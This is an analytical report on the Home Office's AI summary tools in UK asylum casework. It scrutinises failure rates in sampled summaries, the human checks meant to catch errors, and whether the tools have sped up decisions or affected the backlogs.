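Between April and July 2026, the first four months in which every caseworker had ACS, Home Office specialists marked a sample of 203 summaries and failed 45 of them, or 22%. At a second review they failed 30, or 15% of the sample. Both rates are above the pilot's 9%. The failure rate more likely than not rose after the pilot, but it is uncertain by how much, because the pilot and the live sample had different criteria and the Home Office has not explained how it chose the 203 summaries.

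### The 203 sampled summaries

The Home Office checked a small selection of summaries, known as a dip sample, using specialists it calls subject matter experts. Illingworth reports, from a freedom of information response, that 139 summaries passed and 45 failed.

Those two numbers add up to 184, not 203. Illingworth does not explain the other 19, and neither does the Electronic Immigration Network in its account of the October report. They are nearly a tenth of the sample, so they could change the result:

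- If all 19 were acceptable, the failure rate is 22%.
- If specialists never finished marking them, the rate is 45 out of 184, or 24%.
- If all 19 were faulty, the rate is 64 out of 203, or 32%.

The 22% is therefore the lowest possible failure rate for the first review. Only 68% of the sample passed, not the full remaining 78%.

The 19 missing summaries may have been flagged for a second review without having passed or failed. Any summary that fails, or that a specialist flags, goes to this review, and specialists had completed it for 56. Only 45 summaries had failed, so at least 11 of the 56 must have been flagged instead. If the missing 19 were the flagged summaries, 64 needed a second review and eight were still waiting for one when the Home Office replied. But the numbers would also fit if the flagged summaries had passed and the 19 were unfinished forms.

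Of the 56 summaries, 30 (54%) failed the second review. The Open Rights Group divides those 30 by the whole sample to get its 15%. Adding the 15% to the 22% could count some summaries twice, because the same summary can fail both reviews.

The 15% figure may be too low, because second reviewers see only summaries that a colleague has already failed or flagged. They can overturn an unfair fail, but they have little chance of catching a summary that passed when it should have failed. If the first specialists wrongly passed one in ten of the 139, the sample contained about 14 more faulty summaries, and most of them would probably be missing from both percentages.

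The second review also gives some idea of how much specialists disagree about marking summaries, which evidently takes a fair amount of judgement. If all 45 failures were among the 56, reviewers overturned at least 15 of them, or a third.

### What can fail a summary

A summary can fail on only two of the marking form's five criteria. In a September 2026 response that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office said a summary fails if the specialist considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it a consistency score of "2 or below".

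Illingworth takes consistency to mean factual consistency, which requires that a summary contain only what the source supports. Research on automatic summaries usually uses the term the same way. The quoted rule does not give the maximum score. If specialists score from one to five, as is common, a summary that scored 3 could contain some inaccuracies and still pass.

Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary includes the applicant's most important facts. Specialists score it, but a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score.

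The invented interview from earlier, about a shopkeeper whom two men held for three nights, shows the effect. A summary that added a police warrant would probably score badly for consistency and fail. A summary that left out the car outside the mother's house would probably pass, with at worst a low mark for relevance, because it would contain nothing false and would still give a caseworker the outline of the claim.

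Serious omissions can still cause a summary to fail indirectly. If the summary left out the detention altogether, a specialist could well decide that it was no use for orientation. A summary is therefore more likely to pass under the rule if it omits a detail than if it omits the core of the claim. This is only partly reassuring, because some asylum claims depend on many details taken together.

Part of this rule is defensible. The Home Office built ACS to orient caseworkers, and every summary leaves something out, so failing summaries for any missing fact would fail them all. But the relevance criterion is about the most important facts, and it is hard to see why a summary that omits those should pass.

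Specialists already score relevance, so the department could publish the scores for the 203 summaries. Those scores would show more about omissions than the failure rate does.

According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the Open Rights Group noted that the exact procedure for failing a summary was unclear. The rule that Illingworth quotes explains part of the procedure, but not how specialists judge usefulness, whether second reviewers use the same form, or whether specialists read the whole transcript before marking. The last point matters because checking only the summary's statements against the transcript would not reveal omissions.

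### Is 22% really worse than the pilot's 9%?

If specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval for the 22% failure rate is about 17% to 28%. This is roughly the range of true failure rates consistent with finding 45 failures in a sample of this size. For the 30 failures at the second review, the interval is about 11% to 20%. Both intervals are above 9%.

The 9% also has a margin of error. If specialists rejected about 33 of 367 summaries, as the number of logged cases suggests, the interval is about 6% to 12%. The range for the 22% is well above this, while the range for the 15% overlaps it slightly.

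The Open Rights Group calls both live figures "significantly higher" than the pilot's. The difference is statistically significant for the 22% and borderline for the 15%. The 22% is also more comparable to the pilot figure, because the Home Office reports only one round of marking in the pilot.

These calculations deal only with chance. The two checks also differed in other ways:

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
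|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them | 203 |
| Who checked them | Technical specialists | Subject matter experts |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a consistency score of 2 or below |
| Missing important facts | Could lead to rejection | Cannot fail a summary through the relevance score |
| Second review | None reported | For failed or flagged summaries |
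| Failure rate | 9% | 22% at first review; 15% of the sample at second review |

Some of these differences would probably lower the live rate. In the pilot, according to the Home Office, missing information was a reason to remove a summary, but in live use it counts against a summary only if it makes the summary useless for orientation. Small inaccuracies may also pass on the live form. Specialists might therefore fail more than 45 of the 203 summaries if they used the pilot's criteria.

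Judging summaries on usefulness could have raised the failure rate in 2026. The Home Office does not mention usefulness as a ground for rejection in the pilot, so an accurate but badly organised summary might have passed then and failed in 2026. The department has not published how many of the 45 failed on each ground. The case for a real decline in accuracy would be strong if nearly all of them failed on consistency, but much weaker if most were accurate but unhelpful.

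The sampling method is a bigger problem, because a confidence interval cannot correct for a biased sample. Specialists may have concentrated on long interviews, difficult types of claim or the first weeks after the launch, when they might expect more trouble. Any of these would make 22% too high for summaries in general. If they picked short interviews because those are quicker to mark, the figure would be too low.

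Specialists might have included summaries that caseworkers had complained about, but this would not have distorted the results much. The department's reporting inbox received only seven reports in four months. Even if all seven were in the sample and failed, removing them would leave 38 failures out of 196, or 19%.

A real rise would also not be surprising. The pilot covered only two units, and once all caseworkers had ACS, it was probably used on a wider range of claims and interviewing styles. The department may have changed the model or the prompt since 2024.

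The group's claim that live error rates are higher is reasonable, but "more than double" would be too precise a description of the change. The pilot evaluation recommended monitoring to make sure that accuracy "remains the same" in a wider rollout. By that standard, the sample gives the Home Office good reason to investigate.

Specialists could make a better comparison without much difficulty by marking a random sample of live summaries against both sets of criteria. According to Bot Mutiny, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the department regularly checks how well the tools perform and has promised to publish new evaluations of the rollout. Those evaluations will be much more informative if they include the sampling method and a result measured by the pilot's criteria.

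### Did specialists check only 0.3% of summaries?

The Open Rights Group writes in its executive summary that specialists checked "just 0.3% of total generated summaries" between April and July. But the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS generated. The group instead used an estimate of the number of cases, 17,515 a month for four months, or about 70,000. The 203 summaries checked equal 0.29% of that number.

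The figure of 17,515 is ambiguous. Illingworth, who takes it from the October report, describes it as the average number of cases the Home Office "handles" in a month, which could mean deciding a claim, interviewing the applicant or doing any other work on the file. Caseworkers use ACS after an interview and before a decision, so the number of decisions is probably the best available guide to the number of summaries.

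Official counts of decisions are much lower. The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026) reports that 115,872 people received an initial decision in the year to June 2026, or about 9,660 a month. The number of cases is lower still, because this count includes dependants, the family members who are part of someone else's claim.

The size of the queue provides another check. At the end of March 2026, 35,744 cases were awaiting an initial decision, according to that quarter's edition of the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?*. By the end of June the number had fallen to 32,401, according to the next edition (2026). The number of cases that left the queue in those three months is roughly the March figure, plus new cases, minus the June figure.

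The department does not give the number of new cases for exactly those months in these releases, but it reports that 22,234 people claimed asylum between 2 March and 30 June. If all of them claimed after the end of March and each was a separate case, then 35,744 + 22,234 − 32,401 = 25,577 cases left the queue between April and June, or about 8,500 a month. Both assumptions push the result up, and it includes withdrawn claims as well as decisions, but the monthly figure is still less than half of 17,515.

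Broader counts do not reach 17,515 either. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*, part of a reference work on European asylum systems, gives 160,077 outcomes of all kinds for 2025, including withdrawals and administrative closures, or about 13,340 a month. Free Movement, a website on immigration and asylum law, reports 11,950 decisions and 13,028 interviews for September 2025. Together these total 24,978, well above 17,515, so the group's number might include some of each, but that would count many cases twice.

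The table multiplies each monthly figure by four to get a four-month total, then calculates 203 as a share of that total. The official figures come from different periods, so they give only a rough range.

| What the figure counts | Per month | Over four months | 203 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Open Rights Group's figure for cases handled | 17,515 | 70,060 | 0.29% |
| Asylum outcomes of all kinds, 2025 | 13,340 | 53,360 | 0.38% |
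| Asylum interviews, September 2025 | 13,028 | 52,112 | 0.39% |
| People given an initial decision, year to June 2026 | 9,656 | 38,624 | 0.53% |
| Cases leaving the queue, April to June 2026 (high estimate) | 8,526 | 34,104 | 0.60% |

On the two most relevant measures, specialists checked about 0.5% to 0.6% of summaries. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because both measures overstate the number of cases decided. It would be higher still if caseworkers did not use ACS in every case, and some cases have no substantive interview to summarise. But Free Movement reports that practitioners have raised concerns about the Home Office interviewing the same applicant several times. If ACS summarises each interview separately, there could be more summaries than cases, which would lower the share.

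The 0.3% figure is therefore probably too low, and the Open Rights Group should have called it an estimate based on cases. Its main point, that specialists checked only a small share of summaries, still holds. If they had checked even 5%, ACS could have produced no more than about 4,000 summaries in four months, which is hard to believe when every caseworker had the tool.

The 22% could be reliable even though the sample was a small share of the summaries, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many items it contains. A random sample of 203 would give nearly the same confidence interval for 35,000 summaries as for 70,000.

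The low share matters more for the applicants whose summaries nobody checked. In the pilot, specialists removed every summary they considered faulty, but now they can remove only those they find in a small sample. If ACS produced one summary for each of 34,000 cases and the sample was representative, between about 5,000 and 7,600 summaries would have failed the specialists' test in four months. With the group's figure of 70,000 cases, the range would be about 10,400 to 15,500. Both calculations are rough, but in either case caseworkers would have received thousands of faulty summaries.

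A sample of 203 is also too small to find out whether ACS does worse for some applicants than for others. If the sample contained 20 applicants of one nationality and specialists failed the summaries for four of them, the failure rate for that nationality would be 20%, with a confidence interval of about 8% to 42%. ACS could be twice as unreliable for that group as for everyone else, and the difference might well not show up in the sample.

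### What a failed summary means for the decision

Specialists marked the summaries and not the decisions, so the 22% failure rate does not show how many decisions were wrong. Caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, as Norris told Parliament in April. A caseworker who does so may notice the mistake and ignore the summary.

The effect also depends on why the summary failed. A summary that didn't help the caseworker get oriented may have wasted a few minutes, but one with a false statement could have done more harm, particularly if the statement made the applicant appear inconsistent. Some false statements are about facts that don't matter to the claim, though, and others could help the applicant, for instance by describing a vague fear as a definite threat.

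A pass means a specialist found the summary useful for orientation and consistent enough with the interview, not that it was safe to rely on. The summary could still omit the applicant's most important fact, and a caseworker would have less reason to be suspicious if the rest was accurate.

To find out what harm the failures did, the Home Office would need to check the decisions in the 45 cases where the summary failed. In the year to June 2026 it refused 62% of main applicants at the initial decision. If the 45 applicants were typical and all received decisions, it would have refused about 28 of them, many of whom it might have refused even with a perfect summary. Reviewers who had not seen the summaries could reread the refused applicants' transcripts and decide each claim afresh. A different result would not prove that the summary was to blame, because caseworkers disagree about difficult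 claims anyway. The reviewers would therefore need to compare the results with those from a similar number of refusals where the summary had passed. With so few cases they could detect only a large effect, but they might find individual applicants whose refusals the department should reconsider.

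## What stands between a faulty summary and a wrong decision?

The main safeguard is the caseworker. When critics point to errors in the tools, the Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make every decision and must read all the evidence first. A caseworker who reads it carefully can catch most faults in a summary. The department also runs monthly quality checks, but aims to cover only 2% of decisions. Caseworkers can report problems to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Experts also tested APS, but that testing has stopped.

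### The duty to read all the evidence

In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read "all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant" before they decide a claim. Bot Mutiny reported that a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED in October that the tools "cannot be used in isolation".

ACS only writes a summary, so a caseworker still has to decide whether to grant protection. But ministers have not described any feature that would stop a caseworker from reading the summary, skimming the transcript and writing a refusal. Only a rule forbids this, and it doesn't protect applicants unless caseworkers follow it.

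When caseworkers do follow the rule, it is a strong safeguard, because the transcript contains the facts that a summary might omit or distort. In the invented interview with the shopkeeper, a caseworker who reads the whole transcript will come across the car outside the mother's house even if the summary leaves it out. But Norris mentioned no separate duty to compare the transcript with the summary. A caseworker could read "spring, I think" in the transcript, then write the decision from the summary a week later and copy its "March".

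Caseworkers who conducted the interview can also check the summary against their own memory. In the chief inspector's July 2025 survey, 184 of 252 caseworkers (73%) said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who interviews an applicant also decides the claim. High staff turnover weakens this check. Tuckett reports that 882 caseworkers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. When a caseworker leaves between an interview and a decision, a colleague who never met the applicant has to take over.

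Ministers have also been inconsistent about how much the tools matter. On 13 April Norris said that AI would "provide insightful information that further informs outcomes", which implies that inaccurate information from the tools can affect outcomes too.

### Monthly checks on decisions

Home Office reviewers check a sample of interviews and decisions each month. Norris told Parliament that they ask, among other things, whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted to support the claim. According to Illingworth, Norris cited this monthly check again in a June letter, and Anna Turley, who succeeded him as minister in July, confirmed this position in August. Illingworth adds that the monthly check is the only mandatory quality check and that it excludes the ACS summary.

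The Open Rights Group writes that ACS has "no quality assurance", even though specialists marked 203 summaries. This is probably because in asylum casework the term usually means the routine checks on interviews and decisions, and the specialists' marking was a separate dip sample. The group is right if it means that summaries fall outside the routine system, but its wording suggests that nobody checks them at all.

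A reviewer who starts from the decision can still catch some of a summary's errors. Suppose a refusal letter says the shopkeeper gave two different months for the detention. A reviewer who checks the interview transcript will find that the shopkeeper never named a month. An omission is harder to catch this way. If the letter says there is no sign that the men remained interested, the reviewer will notice the error only if they have read the transcript closely enough to remember the car.

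Most decisions never reach a reviewer. Tuckett found that the Home Office had lowered its target for checking decisions from 3.5% to 2%. At that rate, if faulty summaries led to 1,000 wrong decisions, reviewers choosing cases at random would look at about 20 of them and would probably miss the errors in some of those. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the reviewers' work, but some units were not doing so. Where they did, they rated only 38% of the reviewers' assessments satisfactory in the year to October 2025, up from 28% in the year to March 2025.

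The monthly checks are better at detecting a general decline. In the same year, reviewers assessed 3,040 decisions in the main adult units and judged 186 (6%) probably wrong or in breach of special policies such as safeguarding. With random samples of that size, a rise from 6% to 8% the following year would probably show up. The rise would not prove that ACS was responsible, because all caseworkers got the tool at about the same time and other things changed too. To separate the effects, reviewers could record whether the caseworker had used a summary and whether it contained a mistake that reappeared in the decision.

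People outside the department may not be able to make even a simple comparison of decisions before and after ACS. In February 2026 Norris said that the Home Office had delayed publishing its decision-quality data for 2024/25 while it reviewed the method and thresholds for publication. Inspectors had heard of a plan to relabel many unsatisfactory decisions as "correct decisions with errors". The department says the review will make the data more transparent, and it may. But if the definitions change at about the time ACS arrives, the comparison will be hard unless the department publishes figures under both the old and new definitions.

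### The feedback inbox

The Home Office first set up an inbox for caseworkers to report problems with APS. On 28 April, the day after ACS went live, Norris told Parliament that the same approach to evaluation and feedback "is being set out" for the newer tool. So the department had not finished setting out how it would monitor ACS when caseworkers began using it.

Over the next four months, the inbox received seven reports. The dip sample suggests that specialists would have failed at least 5,000 of the summaries caseworkers received in that time. If so, caseworkers reported no more than about one in 700 of those failures.

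Caseworkers may have reported so few faults because they didn't notice them, or because they corrected for them without spending time on an email. Some may not have known about the inbox. Specialists can also fail a summary for being unhelpful, which a caseworker might not think worth reporting. Illingworth argues that every voluntary channel under-reports, so the figure of seven is evidence about the inbox rather than the summaries. That seems right, and it also means the Home Office cannot treat the low figure as a sign that ACS works well.

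Even if caseworkers sent many reports to the inbox, the reports would do little for the applicant whose summary was wrong. A caseworker who reports a fault has already noticed it and can ignore that part of the summary. If the caseworker misses the fault, the inbox does not protect the applicant. Reports can help later applicants if the developers use them to improve the prompt.

### The end of APS testing

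The Home Office had an additional safeguard for APS. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that subject matter experts were still testing the tool with the Country Policy and Information Team, which writes the CPINs. These experts are more likely than a caseworker to know that an answer has left out an important exception. In August, Turley confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

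The department may have decided that it had tested APS enough. But APS needs further testing because the team keeps updating the country documents, and a new document can have a structure or an exception that APS handles badly.

Without expert testing, catching errors in APS summaries depends on caseworkers opening the full country document and on the inbox. Norris said in April that the department had no standard operating procedure for using APS, although caseworkers had received training. The department has given conflicting accounts of that training. Reviewers might notice during the monthly checks that a decision misstates the country evidence, but they see only a few cases.

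The Home Office could resume testing with fairly little effort. According to Norris, the department logs every question caseworkers put to the tool, and the logs can be audited. Each month, the country team could draw a random sample of these questions and mark the answers against the CPINs. The team could mark exactly what caseworkers saw if the department also stores the answers. Otherwise it would have to run the questions again and might get different text.

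### Can caseworkers save time and still read everything?

Ministers say that ACS saves 23 minutes per case, yet they also rely on caseworkers reading all the evidence. In the answer that gave this figure, Norris said that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". But the Home Office measured the saving as less time spent reviewing the transcript, which caseworkers must read to catch a summary's mistakes. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

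That conclusion is too strong, because a summary can make a full reading faster. A caseworker who already knows that a claim concerns a brother's political meetings can see why an early question about the brother matters, and does not have to go back to it later. Academics often read a paper's abstract first for the same reason. A summary could also reduce the time spent taking notes and searching for half-remembered answers, even if the caseworker reads every page.

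The pilot's averages are consistent with this. If a transcript had 50 pages, 72 minutes without ACS would be about 86 seconds a page, and 49 minutes with it would be about 59 seconds. A minute may well be enough to read a page of questions and short answers, but it leaves little time to consider an ambiguous answer. The Home Office has not published the length of the pilot's transcripts, so the real pace could have been quite different.

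But some caseworkers in the pilot said that ACS saved them little time because the summaries had no references to the transcript. Presumably they wanted to check the summaries against it. If so, the caseworkers who check most carefully save the least time, and some of the average saving comes from colleagues who check less.

Managers could also treat the 23 minutes saved as spare capacity and raise targets to match, in which case caseworkers who read transcripts at the old pace would fall behind. There is no evidence that they have done this because of ACS. They did raise productivity targets in July 2025, by which time every unit had APS, but Tuckett does not link the increase to APS.

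If its systems record when caseworkers open a transcript and how far they scroll, the Home Office could compare cases with and without a summary to see whether caseworkers skip pages. It would not have to rely on caseworkers to report their own habits, though the records would not show how attentively they read.

### Do caseworkers notice the mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Psychologists have studied it among pilots, doctors and other professionals. How often people miss a mistake depends on the task, their experience and how visible the mistake is. The rate at which pilots or doctors miss mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how often caseworkers miss them in asylum summaries.

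The Home Office has no such rate for its own staff. Its only evidence on over-reliance is what caseworkers said in the pilot interviews, after using summaries that specialists had already approved.

The tool could be fairly safe or quite dangerous depending on how often caseworkers notice faulty summaries, and that figure is missing. If caseworkers received about 7,500 faulty summaries in four months (22% of 34,000) and noticed the problem in 90% of them, about 750 would go unnoticed. If they noticed half, about 3,700 would. Not all of these would lead to a wrong decision.

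Reading order may matter too. A caseworker who reads the summary first may look in the transcript mainly for what the summary led them to expect. Reading the transcript first and using the summary later as a reminder would reduce this risk, but would probably save less time. A test with practice cases could compare the two orders under caseworkers' usual time limits.

Caseworkers also make mistakes without AI. Inspectors who examined 102 asylum cases from before the ACS rollout found that some caseworkers had recorded or assessed relevant facts poorly. An accurate summary might have drawn attention to some of those facts. If a caseworker would have skimmed the transcript anyway, ACS could improve many decisions and harm others. The pilots were too small to show which effect is larger, and nobody has published a later comparison.

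### What the chief inspector found

Tuckett's report on asylum casework came out in June 2026, but inspectors did most of their work in the second half of 2025, before the ACS rollout. Only six of the 252 caseworkers who answered the inspectors' question about AI had used ACS. The report is therefore good evidence about the conditions in which caseworkers now use ACS, but not about the tool itself.

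Tuckett wrote that the use of AI in asylum casework was "in its infancy" and that the effectiveness and reliability of APS varied. Inspectors found evidence that some staff had used ChatGPT and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. The Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. But the cases show that some staff will break a rule about AI when a tool is convenient, so it is risky to rely on the duty to read all the evidence.

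The survey results suggest that many caseworkers felt they had too little time to work carefully:

| Caseworkers' answer | Number out of 252 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Current targets are not at the right level | 217 | 86% |
| Senior managers prioritise quantity | 211 | 84% |
| Senior managers prioritise quality | 5 | 2% |
| The two-hour target is too short for a thorough interview | 195 | 77% |
| They want to leave within 12 months | 176 | 70% |
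| They do not regularly achieve their targets | 127 | 50% |
| They have received no mentoring | 111 | 44% |

Unhappy caseworkers may have been more likely to respond, so these shares could exaggerate discontent among all staff. Senior managers told inspectors that quality and quantity mattered equally and that the targets were achievable. The Home Office also disputed the account of interviews, saying that since November 2024 it had allowed at least two and a half hours for them, and up to three where necessary.

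Inspectors also examined case files, in addition to the survey, and found caseworkers asking applicants to limit their answers and failing to explore important facts. An internal Home Office team had seen the same thing in autumn 2024, and caseworkers had blamed time pressure. This affects ACS directly, because a summary cannot include what the applicant never had the chance to say.

Hurried work can also lead to wrong grants of protection. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team reviewed 47 grant decisions and found that 37 (79%) were based on too little evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. The review was small, and Tuckett treats it cautiously, but it suggests that some caseworkers were deciding claims without the close reading that the Home Office now presents as the main protection against faulty summaries.

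Tuckett traces the problem partly to recruitment. In 2023 the Home Office quickly hired more than 800 caseworkers without testing whether they could analyse evidence or write decisions. It changed the process in May 2025 and has started a programme to improve quality. Quality scores had begun to rise by October 2025, though no main unit was meeting its target.

The Open Rights Group took up these findings the day after they came out. Its *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* argues that time targets and AI summaries together speed up decisions but make them worse, which pushes more cases to appeal and demoralises staff. The inspection provides good support for the link between time pressure and poor interviews. The added effect of AI summaries is plausible, but the group illustrates it with a diagram and offers no measurements.

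The report also argues that writing a summary helps an officer "order their thinking" before making a decision. This is a good point if caseworkers used to write their own summaries and have stopped. If they went straight from the transcript to the decision letter, ACS has not removed that step.

Caseworkers have to set out their reasons in the decision letter, which can lead them to go back to the evidence. That step may soon change, because Norris said the Home Office was also working on "an asylum letter writing assistant for caseworkers". If the assistant drafted the reasons from an ACS summary, a mistake in the summary could end up in the refusal without the caseworker having to write it.

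### A possible inspection

An inspection of the tools could answer many of these questions. The chief inspector's legal remit includes how decisions are made and the Home Office's information about other countries, so it covers ACS and APS. In October 2026, Sara Alsherif of the Open Rights Group told WIRED that the inspectorate had asked the group for more information while choosing its topics for the next year, as Bot Mutiny reported. The inspectorate told WIRED it knew of concerns about the tools but could not confirm which topics it was considering.

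By early December the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) had not announced an inspection of the AI tools. The ICIBI's *Current inspections* (2026) listed two inspections under way on 27 August, neither about AI. Its *Inspection announcement* (2026) of 14 September concerned foreign national offenders, and its *Call for Evidence* (2026) of 24 September concerned the treatment of children.

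An inspection of the Home Office's pre-appeal review, under way in August, could still produce relevant evidence. In this review, officials reconsider some refusals before a tribunal hears the appeals. Of the refusals they withdrew in 2024, 74% were incorrect or partly flawed. If inspectors look at refusals made after April 2026, they could check whether any flaws began in an ACS summary.

The inspection of asylum casework started in June 2025, and its report came out a year later. At that pace, a dedicated inspection of the tools starting in early 2027 would not produce a public report until early 2028, by which time the tools may well run on a different model. David Bolt, the chief inspector until October 2025, also warned that the inspectorate's budget no longer covered its usual 30 staff, which would "inevitably mean a reduction in inspection activity".

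The chief inspector can make recommendations to the Home Office but cannot order it to suspend or repair a tool. The department can be slow to act on these recommendations. In 2021 inspectors recommended that it urgently publish a service standard for asylum claims, and nearly five years later it had not done so.

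## Have the tools made asylum decisions faster?

Nobody has published evidence that the tools have made asylum decisions faster. The Home Office claims they save up to an hour per case, but this claim still rests on the 2024 pilots. The Open Rights Group replies that caseworkers have made far fewer decisions since April 2026, and that applicants now wait longer between interview and decision. Official statistics support the first point, but the number of decisions depends much more on staffing, policy and the number of claims than on saving an hour per case. Even if caseworkers save the full hour, they would probably decide only about 3% more cases.

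### The promised hour

In its April 2025 press release, the Home Office promised "swifter decisions" that would stop asylum seekers from "being stuck in limbo at the taxpayers' expense", the Electronic Immigration Network reported. The promise concerned applicants' waits as well as caseworkers' time, but the pilots measured only caseworkers' time, which the caseworkers logged themselves. Eagle, then the asylum minister, told LBC the day after the press release that the time savings meant "significant increases in productivity", according to Campbell.

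The government may have calculated the "44 years of time" it promised journalists by counting one hour saved for each of the 90,686 cases waiting at the end of 2024. That comes to 43.6 years of 40-hour weeks without holidays. If this is the source, the government assumed that caseworkers would save the maximum time in every case.

The chief inspector's figures on staff turnover imply that the Home Office had roughly 2,000 asylum caseworkers in 2024/25. Divided among them, those 44 years would come to about 45 hours each, or a little more than one working week. If they spent all of that time on further cases, they would decide about 3% more cases in a year.

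Illingworth points out that the Home Office publicly evaluated the pilot but not the rollout, and it has published no measurement of the time caseworkers save in live use.

### The fall in decisions since April 2026

The Open Rights Group found that the Home Office had made about 42% fewer asylum decisions a month on average since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the mean time from substantive interview to decision was 29% longer, the Electronic Immigration Network reported.

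According to the Home Office, 115,872 people received an initial decision in the year to June 2026, 2% more than the year before. This does not rule out the 42% drop, because only the last three months of that year fall in the group's period. A high number of decisions in autumn and winter could hide a sharp drop in spring.

The size of the queue again allows a rough check, this time in people instead of cases. For 2025, the BBC's *Record 111,000 UK asylum applications in past year, figures show* gives the annual number of claims and the fall in the queue between March and June. For 2026, the lower figure for new claimants assumes claims arrived evenly between 2 March and 30 June, and the higher figure assumes they all arrived after March.

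| People | April to June 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New claimants | about 27,800 | 16,700 to 22,200 |
| Fall in the queue | about 18,500 | about 4,100 |
| Left the queue | about 46,300 | 20,800 to 26,300 |

On these estimates, 43% to 55% fewer people left the queue in spring 2026 than a year earlier. This count includes people who withdrew their claims, so it differs slightly from the Open Rights Group's measure, but the group's figure of a 42% fall in decisions looks about right.

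Later figures also suggest a slowdown. The Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026), published on 26 November, puts the queue at 41,000. If that counts people, as the figures around it do, the queue grew slightly after June. The same page says 96,000 claims were decided "in the last year". That would be a large drop from 115,872 if both figures count people, but "claims" may mean cases, and there are fewer cases than people.

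The quarterly statistics do not include the time between interview and decision, so they can't be used to check the 29% increase. That interval is the better measure for judging ACS, because it is when caseworkers use the tool. But a mean can rise without any new case taking longer. Suppose caseworkers decide ten cases, nine of them 30 days after the interview and one after 300 days. The mean is 57 days. If the next ten include two 300-day cases, the mean rises to 84 days, although the recent cases still took 30. The Home Office has been working through a backlog, so old cases could account for part of the increase. The median, the wait of the applicant in the middle, would be less sensitive to a few very old cases.

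### The shrinking queue

The government could point to the fall in the number of people waiting for an initial decision. The Home Office counted 40,168 at the end of June 2026, which was 56% fewer than a year earlier, 77% below the peak of 175,457 in June 2023, and the lowest number since June 2019.

ACS can have contributed little to the fall in waiting cases. The number fell from about 71,000 in June 2025 to 35,744 in March 2026, before the tool went live, and then to 32,401 by June. More than nine-tenths of the year's fall therefore came before ACS reached all caseworkers.

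All caseworkers had APS throughout that year, so it could have contributed more. But the queue was already shrinking quickly. It fell by about 18,500 people in the last quarter before the full rollout, and by an average of about 12,700 a quarter over the following year.

The Home Office's statisticians attribute the rise in decisions from the year to June 2024 to other factors, including more caseworkers and higher productivity. That rise began before the pilots could have made much difference. The Illegal Migration Act then put on hold many claims made from 7 March 2023 onwards. The government lifted the hold in July 2024, decision-making fully resumed in the last quarter of that year, and the queue then fell every quarter up to June 2026.

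### Other reasons for the slowdown

Spring 2025 was an unusually busy period to compare with because caseworkers were clearing claims that had built up during the hold. They could not have kept up that pace for long, since with about 15,400 people leaving the queue each month and 5,500 joining it, the June 2026 queue would have been empty in about four months.

New claims also fell, by 21% in the year to June 2026 according to the Electronic Immigration Network, and by 33% in the data released in November according to EconoTimes' *UK Net Migration Falls to Provisional 77,000* (2026). But fewer claims cannot be the whole explanation, because about 40,000 people were still waiting and the queue had stopped shrinking.

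Staffing may also explain part of the slowdown. Turnover was high, and most of the caseworkers who left also left the civil service, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Their replacements need training and probably work more slowly at first. The Home Office accepted the chief inspector's recommendation to make quality a core objective again, alongside productivity. If managers have acted on it, some of the slowdown could be a good sign, because caseworkers would be spending more time on claims.

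The outcomes of claims have changed too. The share of Syrian applicants who received protection fell from 98% to 10% in a year, and the share of Pakistanis from 46% to 25%. Across all nationalities, the number of people refused rose by 23%. Caseworkers have to explain refusals in detail, so refusals probably take longer to write than grants. Since 2 March 2026, caseworkers have also had to apply one of two sets of rules on how long refugees can stay, depending on when the person claimed asylum.

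The tools could still have had some effect, since a 3% gain in decisions would be too small to notice alongside a 42% fall. ACS could have slowed caseworkers down while they learned to use it, or it could have saved them an hour per case and made the fall slightly smaller.

### An hour of work and an applicant's wait

Asylum applicants spend most of the process waiting, first for an interview and then for a decision. If a caseworker saves an hour on one claim, that applicant gets a decision an hour sooner. Any larger benefit goes to people further back in the queue, and only if the caseworker uses the hour to start on the next case.

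On the estimates above, roughly 6,000 cases a month left the queue in spring 2026. If the Home Office handled cases strictly in order, someone joining behind 32,401 others would wait about 164 days. Deciding 3% more cases a month would cut that wait by about five days.

The gain would grow over time. If new claims kept arriving at 6,000 a month, the extra decisions would remove about 180 more cases from the queue each month. After a year the queue would be about 2,200 cases shorter than without the tools, and a new applicant would wait about two weeks less. That would help someone living in a hotel room and unsure of their future, but it is a small part of the wait.

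Saving caseworkers' time speeds up decisions only if a shortage of that time is what delays them. A claim can also wait for an interpreter, a medical report or a lawyer, and reading the transcript faster does not shorten those waits. Managers may also use the saved time in other ways, such as replacing fewer of the caseworkers who leave, which would save money without reducing the queue.

### The growing queue for appeals

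Many refused applicants appeal, so their wait continues after the Home Office's decision. The Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2026) distinguishes two main backlogs, one for initial decisions and one for appeals. The initial-decision backlog has shrunk, but by the end of March 2026 the tribunal had 87,450 open asylum appeals, compared with 6,319 in June 2022. *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* (Jones, 2026) reports a record 90,341 at the end of June 2026, nearly three times the number of cases waiting for an initial decision.

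As with the first queue, most of the change in the appeals backlog came before ACS. The number of people waiting for an appeal doubled to just under 70,000 in the year to September 2025. The Migration Observatory's *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog* attributes this to more initial decisions and a higher share of refusals, with about 80,000 refusals in 2025, up from 46,000 in 2024. From March to June 2026, the quarter in which ACS went live, the backlog grew by only about 2,900.

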